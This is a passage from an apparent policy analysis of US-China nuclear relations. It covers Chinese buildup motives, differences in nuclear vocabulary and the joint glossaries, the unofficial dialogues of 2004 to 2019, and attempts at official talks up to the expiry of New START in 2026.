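Kristensen and colleagues suspect that several motives combined, and they are probably right, but it should become easier to judge which one matters most. If China were preparing for limited war over Taiwan, it would probably assign a growing share of its warheads to regional missiles and train their crews to use nuclear and conventional weapons together. One brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly already has both missions. Intelligence agencies might also find orders or exercises for small nuclear strikes before any enemy nuclear attack, which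 would be much stronger evidence than the missiles themselves.

If Beijing mainly wanted secure retaliation, it would spend heavily on warning, communications and quieter submarines, and would stop adding warheads once it felt safe. If it were more concerned with status, it might leave many silos empty for years but would be reluctant to stop well short of the American total. The recent slowdown in warhead production does not show which motive is stronger, because Beijing could have enough warheads for now, be waiting for missiles, or be short of plutonium. Its response to Golden Dome should be more informative. If the United States cut the programme back sharply and China kept building at the same speed, fear for its ability to retaliate would be a much weaker explanation for the buildup.

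## Differences of vocabulary and the joint glossaries

Analysts who classify China's nuclear posture rely partly on translations of Chinese texts. In the unofficial talks, the two sides could understand a word differently even when the interpreter had chosen its accepted equivalent. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic concepts. Some disagreements shrank once participants understood each other's terms, but the dispute over vulnerability continued until the talks ended, which suggests that language was not the main obstacle.

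### Deterrence and *weishe*

The usual Chinese word for deterrence is *weishe* (威慑). American strategists distinguish deterrence, such as warning an opponent not to invade an island, from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something, such as leave an island it has occupied. *Weishe* can suggest both, and its second character means to frighten. Santoro and Gromoll recall that Chinese participants heard a hint of blackmail in the word and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening deterrence. The American meant discouraging an attack, but a Chinese listener who remembered the nuclear threats of the 1950s could reasonably hear a plan to intimidate China.

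Chinese specialists nevertheless apply *weishe* to their own forces. Glosny and Twomey (2010), in *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V*, describe an unofficial meeting in Hawaii in May 2010 at which small groups compared their understanding of a dozen terms. One was *youxiao kekao weishe*, or "effective and reliable deterrence". A Chinese expert preferred "assured" to "reliable", although Chinese writers normally use a different word, *quebao*, for the "assured" in mutual assured destruction. An analyst could therefore take a translator's choice of "assured" as evidence that China has a posture of assured retaliation. Other Chinese participants said the phrase was out of date because the government now preferred "lean and effective".

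"Limited deterrence" is also easy to misread. Johnston used "limited" for the kind of war a force would fight, but in English the word could describe the size of the force. The Chinese participants in Hawaii called "minimum deterrence" a "dynamic and relative term", though the phrase can misleadingly suggest a fixed number of weapons.

Glosny and Twomey think some terms lost part of their meaning through repeated translation. Chinese specialists had translated American terms from the 1950s to study American doctrine, then used the Chinese versions to explain their own views to Americans. "Escalation control" was one example. Two Americans pointed out that Chinese doctrinal texts often mention controlling war and escalation, which sounds like limited deterrence. A Chinese expert replied that nuclear weapons could help keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear, but China saw no use for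 them in controlling a nuclear war once it had begun.

The groups also discussed *zhongdian fanji*, or "key point counterattack", a phrase that one Chinese expert traced to General Zhang Aiping in the mid-1990s. An American could easily take it to mean strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces. The Chinese experts denied this and said that a country with few weapons had to choose its targets carefully, but they did not explain how China would choose them.

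If these explanations are right, some of the textual evidence for limited deterrence is weaker than it looks in English. But one would expect Chinese experts to give Americans these explanations either way, and a better translation could not show whether the officers who write China's war plans agree.

### Stability, balance and parity

"Strategic stability" has an exact Chinese equivalent, *zhanlue wending*, but both terms have broad and narrow meanings. Zhu (2024), in *Talk, Talk, Talk*, cites three meanings that Edward Warner, an American defence official, set out in 2011. The narrowest is the usual American one. A broader meaning is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the world. Warner's list shows that the American vocabulary included the broad meaning that many Chinese preferred.

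The meaning given to "strategic stability" largely determined what the two governments would discuss. The narrow meaning covers warheads and missile defence, while the broadest could include trade, alliances and China's place in Asia. According to Zhu, who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, PLA officials proposed a dialogue in 2017 that would also cover politics, economics, science and technology. The Americans seem to have understood the proposal, but they rejected it because they wanted to keep to their narrower subject.

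The organisers of the 2010 meeting had not asked for agreed definitions, but the participants did agree to define a stable nuclear relationship as one in which both sides agree that they feel secure. This definition was easy to accept because it did not specify what would make either side feel secure.

The Chinese participants distinguished strategic stability from strategic balance (*zhanlue pingheng*) and said neither required equal numbers. "Parity" was more confusing. Americans normally use it to mean roughly equal forces, but the PLA dictionary reportedly defines it as mutual vulnerability, which China did want. Chinese participants repeatedly assured the Americans that China was not seeking parity, so they must have been using the word in its American sense.

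If a Chinese officer called for parity in the dictionary's sense, an American listener might conclude that China planned to build thousands of warheads. One conversation could clear up that misunderstanding, but it would not remove the American fear of a Chinese "sprint to parity", which came from doubts about what China would build.

### Transparency

"Transparency" was easier to translate, but the two sides disagreed about whether it meant openness about intentions or about numbers and plans. At the 2010 meeting, Chinese experts had to cite American estimates of China's stockpile.

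One American there asked how China turned "lean and effective" into decisions about the size of its force, and said that a clear answer was the kind of transparency Washington wanted. The Chinese gave no specific answer. A full explanation of the phrase would have revealed how many weapons China thought it needed.

According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese wanted more trust before they disclosed more, while the Americans expected disclosure to create trust. One Chinese participant compared the American requests to a house guest asking to see the bedroom and look in the closets. Zhu writes that China favours transparency that is "gradual, fair, acceptable and nonreciprocal", which would let China disclose less than the United States.

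In later meetings, several Chinese participants said that "structured verification", meaning checks tied to a particular agreement, might be easier to accept than general openness. The new term was promising because such checks would cover only what China had agreed to limit, so it could keep the rest of its programme secret.

### The 2008 glossary

Scientists from the two countries had already tried to sort out the vocabulary in print. The arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control began meeting in 1988, as Yao Yunzhu notes in Roberts's collection. They often found that they interpreted the same term differently, and in April 2006 they considered compiling a glossary together. The US Department of Energy sponsored the project, which produced the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security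 Glossary* of about 1,000 terms. Its American publishers unveiled it on 20 November 2008, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).

The five American members included the physicist Richard Garwin and Johnston, whose work on limited deterrence had started much of the argument about China's posture. Tian Dongfeng of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, led a Chinese team of ten. Seven of the others came from the academy or from a physics institute in Beijing. Roberts was one of the American reviewers, and the Chinese reviewers included a researcher from the PLA's armaments department. The members and reviewers were well qualified to catch a mistranslation, but they could not commit their governments to a definition.

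The Chinese team drew up the first list of terms, and the two teams revised it by email and in joint meetings until November 2007. For most terms, they simply paired the English and Chinese words. If a term had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. If a term was used in different ways even within one language, they printed the different meanings. They took definitions from international documents where possible, and otherwise from government publications or standard reference works. The National Academies had planned definitions for about 100 of the terms.

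The compilers did not settle on a single meaning for some terms, including "active defence". In the Chinese sense, it is a national military strategy under which China strikes only after an enemy has struck, uses military preparation and political struggle to prevent war, and, if war comes, attacks to achieve defensive aims. In the American sense, it means limited offensive action and counterattacks to deny an enemy a contested area. An American who knew only the American meaning could mistake a statement of China's whole strategy for a remark about tactics.

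The glossary lists only about 50 terms under nuclear strategy. It has separate entries for deterrence, compellence and nuclear blackmail, which at least distinguishes three ideas that *weishe* can cover. It also includes minimum, limited and maximum deterrence.

The compilers placed strategic stability in a separate list on arms control and international security. The list includes crisis stability and arms-race stability, but also "hegemonism" and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, China's long-standing formula for relations between states. It therefore suits both the broad Chinese meaning of strategic stability and the narrow American one. The compilers put transparency in the section on treaty verification, with seals, satellites and inspections, which is close to the kind of transparency Americans usually want from China. Defence white papers, through which Beijing prefers to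 explain itself, are listed under confidence-building measures.

Neither list of strategic terms includes parity, mutual vulnerability or absolute security, although mutual assured destruction appears. The compilers may have avoided these terms because they were contentious, or the physicists may have been more interested in other subjects. Much of the glossary concerns reactors, nuclear materials and methods of detection. For the terms they did include, the compilers wanted Chinese and English speakers at least to understand each other's usage where they could not agree on a meaning.

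### The five-power glossary

The National Academies say that the scientists' work led to an official project, the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*. China led the project, and the five recognised nuclear powers presented the glossary to the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It carried more authority than the 2008 glossary because governments had approved it. But all five had to accept the same text, so each could resist wording that might later be used against it.

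Beijing and Washington still had no common definition of strategic stability nine years later. Zhu wrote in December 2024 that Chinese and American scholars, let alone officials, had not reached a consensus on its meaning or scope. The term is harder to agree on than a technical one such as "spent fuel", because a government that accepted the other's definition would also accept much of its agenda for talks. Zhu wants unofficial meetings to work out a definition before officials take up the question. Such meetings might help, but scholars cannot decide for their governments whether trade or missile defence belongs on the agenda.

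### Disputes that survived translation

The dispute over mutual vulnerability is the best test of how much language mattered, because both sides understood the phrase. According to Santoro and Gromoll, senior American participants readily acknowledged that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. But they said no president could admit this publicly, and endorsing "strategic stability with China" was as far as Washington could go.

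In 2010 the Chinese asked whether the Obama administration's new Nuclear Posture Review amounted to official acceptance of mutual vulnerability. The Americans answered that the administration had not used the phrase but had meant to send a positive signal. The Chinese seemed partly satisfied, since they could read "strategic stability" as tacit acceptance, but they kept asking for an explicit pledge.

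The Obama administration could offer China "strategic stability" because the term was vague and did not clearly commit the United States to accepting mutual vulnerability. If the two governments had agreed on a definition that included this commitment, Washington might have had to stop using the term. A more precise vocabulary would probably have exposed the dispute over vulnerability sooner without resolving it.

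Chinese participants also misunderstood American policy on first use, only partly because of translation. Some continued to think that because Washington refused to make a no-first-use pledge, it must plan to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans corrected them repeatedly, but did not always describe their own policy the same way. In 2010 American participants said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only as a last resort, but Santoro and Gromoll write that this was not American policy.

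Working through differences of vocabulary took four or five years, nearly a third of the time the talks lasted, and even this estimate may be too low. In 2010, six years after the talks began, Glosny and Twomey still considered strategic stability the most important term to discuss further. Chinese participants also said that when Obama proposed official nuclear talks, they had not fully understood what he wanted to discuss. They later warmed to the American meaning of strategic stability, but by then the first Trump administration was abandoning the concept.

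The understanding participants had built up was also easy to lose. Zhu writes that military reforms and personnel changes have put PLA officers who do not know the traditional concepts well in charge of strategic stability. A glossary could help these officers learn the terms faster, but the Chinese experts who already knew the terms had limited influence at home. By the mid-2010s several of these experts favoured official talks, and one told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

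## The unofficial nuclear dialogues from 2004

Most Chinese experts who learned the American nuclear vocabulary did so in two series of unofficial talks, one in Beijing and the other in Hawaii. Roberts counts 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in each place. The Pentagon spent about $5 million on them, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. The two governments held hardly any official talks on nuclear weapons in that time, so these meetings were almost the only place where American officials and Chinese officers could discuss the subject at length.

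### Who met

The talks grew out of an informal roundtable that Bates Gill, an American specialist on China, convened in Beijing in 2002. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, wanted the American and Chinese armed forces to "demystify" themselves to each other. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to reduce the dangers from weapons of mass destruction, paid for the meetings. Nobody set precise objectives at the start.

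CSIS ran the first few meetings. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School. Their main Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which is close to the PLA, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is close to the foreign ministry.

The first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, had 29 participants, who presented papers and answered questions. After 2009 attendance rose to more than 80. Yao Yunzhu writes in Roberts's collection that the Chinese side then included staff officers, diplomats, weapons scientists and academics, and the American side included senior officials and retired four-star commanders. The Hawaii meetings were smaller and more academic. In June 2014 China sent 13 people, its largest delegation there up to that point, according to *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue,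 Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs 2014).

The officers who operate China's nuclear missiles did not join the dialogues until 2009, according to Yao, and they came as observers. Santoro and Gromoll recall them sitting against the back wall and rarely speaking. Later they moved to the table, and retired officers, then serving ones, presented papers. Americans had few other chances to meet them.

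The organisers asked participants not to quote one another by name. Even so, the Chinese participants took three to five years to start saying when a policy was under review or in dispute at home. Yao recalls being especially impressed by an American briefing on how the United States and Russia verify their nuclear cuts, and by a detailed account of China's nuclear modernisation from Hu Side, whom she calls the country's top nuclear scientist.

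### When the decline began

Yao and Roberts both divide the talks into three phases, but they disagree about when the talks began to falter. Yao describes a period of exploration until 2009, "golden times" until 2017, and a decline under the Trump administration. In Roberts's account, each side first explained its policies and then revealed more of the debates behind them, before the talks lost momentum in the third phase. He gives no single date for that phase, but he could already see the limits of the process in 2009, when Yao's golden period began.

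By then the participants had listed many mistaken beliefs each country held about the other, but found that leaders seemed uninterested in correcting them. The Americans suspected that Chinese leaders would rather keep their grievances and use them to criticise US policy. The Chinese were disappointed that Washington had not adopted no first use or otherwise changed its nuclear policy in response to their concerns. By 2015 American participants were warning of a "closing window of opportunity".

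Both accounts can be true if the conversation was improving while its effect on the two governments was not. Yao gives most weight to who came and what they were willing to discuss, and 2009 was a great improvement on both. At an online workshop held in September 2020 to review the talks, the Chinese participants mainly blamed the decline on the Trump administration's combative approach. That approach did damage, but it cannot explain the problems Roberts noticed eight years before Trump took office.

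Some of the causes were more mundane. The meetings became repetitive because new participants had to be brought up to date. Roberts also thinks the talks benefited in the middle years from research that the Pentagon agency paid for between meetings, which gave the participants something new to discuss. Once that work stopped, the talks slowed down.

### Strategic stability

In the early meetings the Americans presented crisis stability and arms-race stability as lasting concerns and argued that missile defences could be stabilising. The Chinese were reluctant to adopt ideas from the Cold War. Over the next decade they became more willing to discuss stability in American terms, though not steadily.

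By June 2014 the participants in Hawaii were considering a joint statement on strategic stability. They also discussed visits to each other's missile-defence sites, notice of missile-defence tests and Chinese attendance at mock inspections under New START. A Chinese participant gave an unusually specific rule for the size of China's force. If American defences could intercept 200 missiles, he said, China would need 300, and if they could intercept 500, it would need 600.

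Under this rule 100 missiles must always get through, which Glosny and colleagues considered a much higher requirement than Chinese participants had mentioned before. Two years later Li Bin called the same number of surviving weapons sufficient. But the rule does not count the missiles China would lose in a first strike. If only half survived, China would need 600 missiles to have 300 left to fire at a defence that could stop 200. The Americans had often asked how China decided what was enough, and this was a better answer than "lean and effective". It still offered little reassurance, because it set no upper limit on the Chinese force and tied its size to American defences, which Washington would not agree to restrict.

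In Beijing the following February, Chinese experts seemed to be looking for a definition of stability between a good overall relationship and the American-Soviet model, according to Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015), in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*. A Chinese speaker said that relations with the United States were not stable, or were stable only in a fragile way, because American forces had "absolute supremacy". Some of his colleagues took American worries about a Chinese sprint to parity as proof that Washington wanted to stay superior. The Americans answered that reducing forces to parity was very different from building up to it, but this did not satisfy those colleagues.

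Accounts of the dialogues' last few years conflict. Roberts recalls that Chinese participants again complained regularly about absolute security, and that some blamed the Obama administration for never defining strategic stability precisely. Santoro and Gromoll stress that the Chinese were warming to the American idea of stability. Some members of the same delegation may have been complaining while others were warming to the idea. At the 2020 workshop both sides still wanted to organise future talks around strategic stability, although the Chinese wanted the version that Li calls asymmetric. The Chinese had come to accept the subject, but they still had no answer to the question they had been asking since the first meetings, which was whether Washington would leave their retaliatory force alone.

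### Crisis management and tabletop exercises

Chinese participants at first vetoed crisis management as a topic. They thought nobody could control a nuclear war, so they saw little to manage. The Americans worried that the Chinese were not taking the danger of unplanned escalation seriously enough.

The two sides eventually agreed to study nuclear crises through tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments responding to an invented scenario. The Chinese participants spoke more freely in these games and in small groups than in full sessions. They also spoke more freely when the crisis was between fictitious countries, or between two other countries such as India and Pakistan. The players discussed attacks on satellites, the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, and how one country putting its nuclear forces on alert might tempt the other to strike first.

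One exchange exposed a dangerous mistake by some Chinese participants, who reasoned that American forces depended so heavily on satellites that the United States would have to back down if China quickly destroyed its satellites. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might, in some circumstances, even justify a nuclear response. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese seemed incredulous. Afterwards both sides took the connection between space, cyber and nuclear weapons much more seriously. This exchange is probably the best evidence that the dialogues were worthwhile, provided the correction reached the officers who plan such attacks.

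The Americans wanted to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, so they told the Chinese they were worried about China's practice of basing nuclear and conventional missiles together. Roberts reports that the Chinese said these worries made them more confident in the practice. Presumably they thought an enemy afraid of hitting nuclear missiles by accident would hesitate to attack the conventional ones.

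At a critical point in an exercise on North Korea, the Americans asked the Chinese team what China would do, and the team asked what the United States would recommend. The Chinese later explained in private that they had to be careful, because it would cause trouble for Beijing if Pyongyang learned that China was discussing the collapse of the North Korean government with Americans.

The Chinese participants would not discuss joint management of a crisis over Taiwan, because Beijing considers the island a domestic matter, but they did discuss how a war there might escalate. According to Roberts, each side believed that the other would face the decision to escalate, and each thought that its own stake was larger and made its threats more credible. If the two governments also believe this, each will expect the other to give way. A Taiwan crisis was the hardest to put on the agenda, although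 it was the one for which the exercises would have been most useful.

By 2015 both sides wanted better hotlines and more work on avoiding crises, particularly those that a third country might start, but they still disagreed about where to begin. Santoro (2022) writes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the United States wants working-level arrangements to prevent escalation, while China wants political leaders to settle the main disputes first. Chinese participants pointed to the technical exchanges that American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began in the 1990s, which ended in 1998 amid congressional allegations of Chinese spying. They concluded that cooperation between specialists could do harm if the two countries' leaders did not trust each other.

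At the 2020 workshop, however, Chinese experts proposed new work on managing political and military crises, supported by tabletop exercises. This was a considerable change from vetoing the topic, although the experts could not commit the PLA to the work.

### Divided experts and an unpersuaded leadership

From the late 2000s, Chinese participants regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. In Hawaii in 2014, one said that China's missile submarines were more survivable than its land-based missiles and would be stabilising, while another said that the current submarines were noisy and so might not be. Such disagreements suggested that the Chinese participants were giving at least some of their own opinions.

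They also disagreed about whether China should accept the Obama administration's offer of official nuclear talks. Roberts writes that the Communist Party rejected "the apparently unanimous advice of the expert community" to accept. Santoro and Gromoll likewise report that many Chinese participants promised to recommend official talks after Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013.

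The advice does not appear to have been unanimous, judging by Cossa and colleagues' report on the February 2015 meeting. Chinese participants continued to insist that conditions were "not ripe" for fuller official talks, and only some of them said they wanted to strengthen the official channel. Senior participants doubted that officials would have time to examine the issues as thoroughly as the unofficial meetings did. They also said official talks would be impossible if China had to reveal the exact size of its arsenal.

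Some of these experts may have defended the official position in front of eighty people while giving their superiors different advice. Others may have changed their minds after 2015. Roberts adds that even among those who favoured official talks, some wanted to understand and reduce nuclear risks, while others mainly wanted another opportunity to condemn American weapons.

Lewis Dunn, a former American arms-control official who attended many of the meetings, writes in the same collection that Americans never learned why the time was not ripe or when it would be. One possible reason is that the unofficial talks already gave Beijing much of what it wanted. Chinese participants eventually argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. Beijing declined an official briefing on THAAD, but Chinese experts accepted one at the unofficial talks and asked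 detailed questions, learning about the system without their government having to offer anything in return.

### How the series ended

Before 2018 the Chinese rarely cancelled or postponed a meeting, even when American arms sales to Taiwan angered Beijing. In 2018 they said they were not ready to host the autumn meeting in Beijing, citing new American sanctions on the PLA's weapons-development department and its head. The Hawaii meetings continued in April 2018 and late spring 2019, but no missile officers attended the last one.

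In 2019 the Chinese would not commit to a meeting in Beijing that autumn either. The Americans suspended the series and gave them until March 2020 to reschedule. The Chinese did not reschedule, and the Pentagon agency formally ended its sponsorship that month.

According to Yao, the Americans gave their Chinese partners four reasons for ending the series. The Chinese organiser had not responded to repeated requests for a new Beijing meeting, fewer senior Chinese were attending, China's growing and secretive arsenal now required official talks, and the unofficial talks had failed to bring those about. Roberts adds that Washington had threatened for years to end the series if Beijing kept refusing official talks, and some officials thought it had to carry out the threat. They also thought each meeting was producing fewer new insights, and the agency wanted to spend the money on talks among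 allies.

Yao and Li Bin emphasise that it had become difficult for Chinese experts to attend the dialogues. American visas were harder to get, and several participants reported harassment at American airports. Sanctions also affected organisations that had traditionally taken part. At the 2020 workshop, Chinese participants said that an unrealistic American wish for official talks had hindered unofficial talks that benefited both countries.

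The Americans had good reason to be frustrated, but it is hard to see how ending the series helped them. It had cost about a third of a million dollars a year, which is very little for the Pentagon. Beijing did not give in to the threat, and by late 2020 Washington had neither official talks nor a regular unofficial substitute. Chinese complaints about visas are fair, but they do not explain why China failed to hold the two meetings in Beijing, which Chinese participants could have attended without visas.

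### What the talks achieved

Roberts calls the series a success that exceeded expectations and lists ten gains. The Americans learned what China's nuclear strategy was and the reasoning behind it, and explained their own. The two sides corrected some misperceptions and moved closer on some issues. American participants reinforced Washington's messages about deterrence, tried out a few ideas for US policy and helped newly appointed officials learn the subject. Chinese experts became better at explaining American policy to their leaders. The talks also trained younger specialists and created a community of experts with a shared vocabulary.

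Against these he sets four disappointments:

- The two sides did not agree on what threatened strategic stability or how to reduce the danger.
- They developed no shared and realistic picture of a better military relationship.
- They failed to start official talks.
- They left many useful subjects unexplored.

Nearly all the gains were in the participants' knowledge and contacts, while the first three disappointments involved matters that required agreement between the two governments. Roberts admits that American policy did not adapt to what participants learned. For example, Washington kept giving China the same assurances about missile defence even after Chinese experts had explained why these did not reassure them. He also found American thinking about China underdeveloped, because Washington still designed its nuclear policy mainly around Russia and its missile-defence policy mainly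 around North Korea.

Other participants judged the talks differently. Yao calls them "successful and fruitful" and thinks they improved the advice that both governments received. Santoro and Gromoll describe mixed success. They concede that China received more information but think the United States received more valuable information, because much of what Americans explained was already public. Dunn, the most critical, writes that nearly two decades of dialogue did too little to stop the two countries sliding towards confrontation. In his view, participants kept repeating the same complaints and failed to build on what they had agreed at earlier meetings. For instance, experts from each country gave separate briefings on missile defence, but no one followed up with a joint study.

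Whether the talks failed also depends on their purpose. Roberts says they began without clear objectives, whereas Santoro and Gromoll say the main American purpose was to prepare for official talks. They failed by that standard, but Chinese participants thought it was the wrong one because they considered unofficial talks worth having in themselves.

All of these judges took part in the meetings, and several helped organise them. The agency that paid for the talks also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review. The judges admit serious failures, which suggests that their assessments are honest, but people who have spent years on a project may be inclined to think it worthwhile. Their accounts are also not fully independent of one another. Santoro helped write the 2015 meeting report, and he and Gromoll later relied on such reports for their review. Most of the record is American, and it usually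 attributes quotations only to "a Chinese participant", so readers cannot tell whether a view changed or a different person was speaking.

Chinese participants said they briefed their leaders afterwards, but these accounts include no Chinese government document showing that the briefings changed a decision. Two years after the review, Santoro asked whether the talks had been small steps towards official dialogue or "merely" talk shops, and concluded that the question was almost certainly unanswerable. He still thought both countries had benefited, but he now complained that participants had spent most of their time explaining their positions and very little trying to narrow their differences.

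### Meetings since 2019

Academics from the two countries held Track 2 talks in Beijing in autumn 2019, after the last Hawaii meeting. The Chinese participants said that American reconnaissance flights and ships near their coast, where the PLA has strategic forces, could lead China to increase its nuclear force. Some also wanted to protect the nuclear relationship from the growing political and economic rivalry.

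Specialists met online during the pandemic, but only rarely, according to Santoro. When outside researchers discovered China's new silo fields in 2021, experts who had spent years discussing the purpose of a small Chinese force therefore had few chances to discuss why it was becoming much larger.

They met in person again in Shanghai in March 2024. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* is a translation of an article about the meeting by Liu, a Chinese participant who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing. Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI wrote the introduction. Liu thought that earlier points of agreement were weakening and that the two sides increasingly disagreed even about the facts.

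Liu was most troubled by a well-known American scholar, whom he does not name. In earlier talks, Liu writes, Americans had said that the United States could accept its vulnerability to China but would not say so publicly. The scholar now said that the United States could accept Chinese retaliation with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds, which he called an "existential threat".

This quantified a disagreement that the phrase "mutual vulnerability" had partly hidden. Li Bin and the Chinese participant in Hawaii had both thought in terms of about a hundred warheads, far above the scholar's limit. Even the force that CSIS projected for the 2030s, which would have fewer than 30 working warheads left after an American attack, might exceed that limit.

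Like Li, Liu argues that a stronger Chinese force would be stabilising. He asks whether Washington, if it still objects, plans to threaten China with nuclear weapons in a crisis.

His argument about crisis stability is persuasive, but it does not necessarily justify his suspicion. Americans might object because they fear that a more secure China would take greater risks over Taiwan. Some American scholars in Shanghai also asked how China could keep modernising its forces while refusing to negotiate about them. Liu replied that arms control could reduce nuclear risks without reducing weapons.

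Liu's account is one participant's report of remarks by an unnamed scholar who did not speak for Washington. It shows that a prominent American was willing to say this to Chinese colleagues, but not how many other Americans agreed. The two groups did generally agree that new technologies, including AI and hypersonic weapons, could speed up a crisis and make it harder to manage, although they differed over how these technologies would affect strategic stability.

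In 2014, participants at the Hawaii meeting considered advance notice of certain missile tests. They included serving PLA officers, and American officials attended as observers. Participants at the Track 2 meeting of July 2025 again discussed advance notice of launches, but the Americans there had to take the idea to the State Department themselves.

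## Attempts at official nuclear talks, to November 2026

American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold nuclear talks several times since 1997. They have adopted very few measures to make a nuclear accident or misunderstanding less likely, and they have never agreed on a numerical limit on their weapons.

### Summit promises, 1997 to 2008

When Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October 1997, he and Bill Clinton promised in a joint statement to "build toward a constructive strategic partnership". They agreed that senior officials would consult regularly on arms control, among other subjects, and that the two leaders would have a direct communications link. In Beijing the following June, they declared that neither country would target its nuclear weapons at the other. This did little to reduce the risk of war, because neither side could check the other's targets and a crew can retarget a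 missile within minutes.

The arms-control consultations lasted less than two years. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but China broke off the consultations and high-level military contacts.

In April 2006, at American urging, George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to a narrower effort, in which the general who commanded China's missile force would visit US Strategic Command to begin a dialogue on nuclear strategy. The general never went. Defence officials from the two countries met once to discuss nuclear strategy, in April 2008. That October the Bush administration announced about $6.5 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, and China suspended military contacts. The sales probably ended any chance of a second meeting that year, but they cannot explain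 why the first took two years to arrange.

### Invitations from Obama and Trump

In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration invited China to a high-level dialogue on strategic stability. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, proposed in Beijing in January 2011 that civilian and military officials discuss nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber issues together. His Chinese counterpart said he would study the idea. The two governments started a Strategic Security Dialogue that May, but it concentrated on cyber and maritime disputes, and Beijing accepted little discussion of nuclear weapons. In 2017 the PLA proposed talks that would also cover politics and economics, but the offer failed because the Americans wanted a narrower subject.

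The first Trump administration asked for much more. It wanted China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits to replace New START, which was due to expire in early 2021. In June 2020 its envoy, Marshall Billingslea, put Chinese flags in front of empty seats at a meeting with the Russians in Vienna, although China had already refused to come. Fu Cong replied the next month that China would happily join "the next day" if the United States reduced its stockpile to China's level. This would have meant a cut of more than 90 percent, and Fu said he knew it would not happen.

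By October Billingslea was seeking a short freeze with Russia and no longer insisted that China join at once. Washington had tied equal limits to talks on avoiding an accident, which made it easier for Beijing to refuse all nuclear talks. China had a strong argument against equal limits, because its arsenal was much smaller, but a much weaker one against discussing how to avoid an accident.

### The Biden talks and their suspension

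After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by video in November 2021, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said they had agreed to look at beginning discussions on strategic stability. He cautioned that these would be less developed than the American talks with Russia. No nuclear talks followed for almost two years. In August 2022, China cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

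US and Chinese officials finally met in Washington on 6 November 2023, shortly before the Biden–Xi summit in California. According to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, China called the meeting "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans asked for more transparency and for steps to reduce strategic risks, but made little progress.

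In July 2024 China announced that it had suspended the consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but that was probably not the whole reason. Two months earlier Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms-control official, had told senators that China had declined a second meeting and had given no substantive reply to American proposals. China may already have objected to the arms sales by then.

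Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, argues that China has treated nuclear talks as a way to win concessions on Taiwan. The suspensions of 2008 and 2024 fit his view, but the break in 1999 had nothing to do with Taiwan. Washington also links nuclear talks to other disputes. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow, which had met three times, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

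### Notice of missile tests

China has nevertheless taken one of the steps that American officials wanted, without signing anything. It told the United States in advance about two missile tests over the Pacific, in September 2024 and July 2026. Only the 2026 missile was launched from a submarine, although ECFR describes both that way. In 2024 China's defence ministry announced that the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, had fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some notice and welcomed it.

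Advance notice of a missile test helps because a satellite can detect a launch within a minute or two but cannot tell whether the missile carries a warhead. An officer who knows that China plans to fire one missile towards an empty part of the ocean has an innocent explanation for the launch. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. China has a notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States.

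A voluntary practice is less useful than an agreement because China can stop giving notice during a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous. Its notices of two unusual tests over the Pacific also do not cover the many missiles it fires within its own territory. Still, China has warned Washington twice and has long accepted a formal duty to warn Moscow, so secrecy cannot be its main reason for refusing an agreement with the United States. ECFR considers a three-way notification agreement among the more feasible short-term steps. It also suggests that China set up a round-the-clock centre to send and receive such notices, as the United States and Russia have done. On 11 September 2001, Washington used its centre to assure Moscow that the American alert was not aimed at Russia.

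### The end of New START

New START, which Biden had extended by five years in 2021, expired in February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing these limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

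Trump had a reason to want a different treaty, since New START did not limit China's arsenal, the only one of the three that was growing quickly. But New START's expiry gave China another reason to refuse. Beijing had always said that the countries with the most weapons should cut first, and those countries no longer had any legal limit on their nuclear forces.

### What each government meant by stability in 2026

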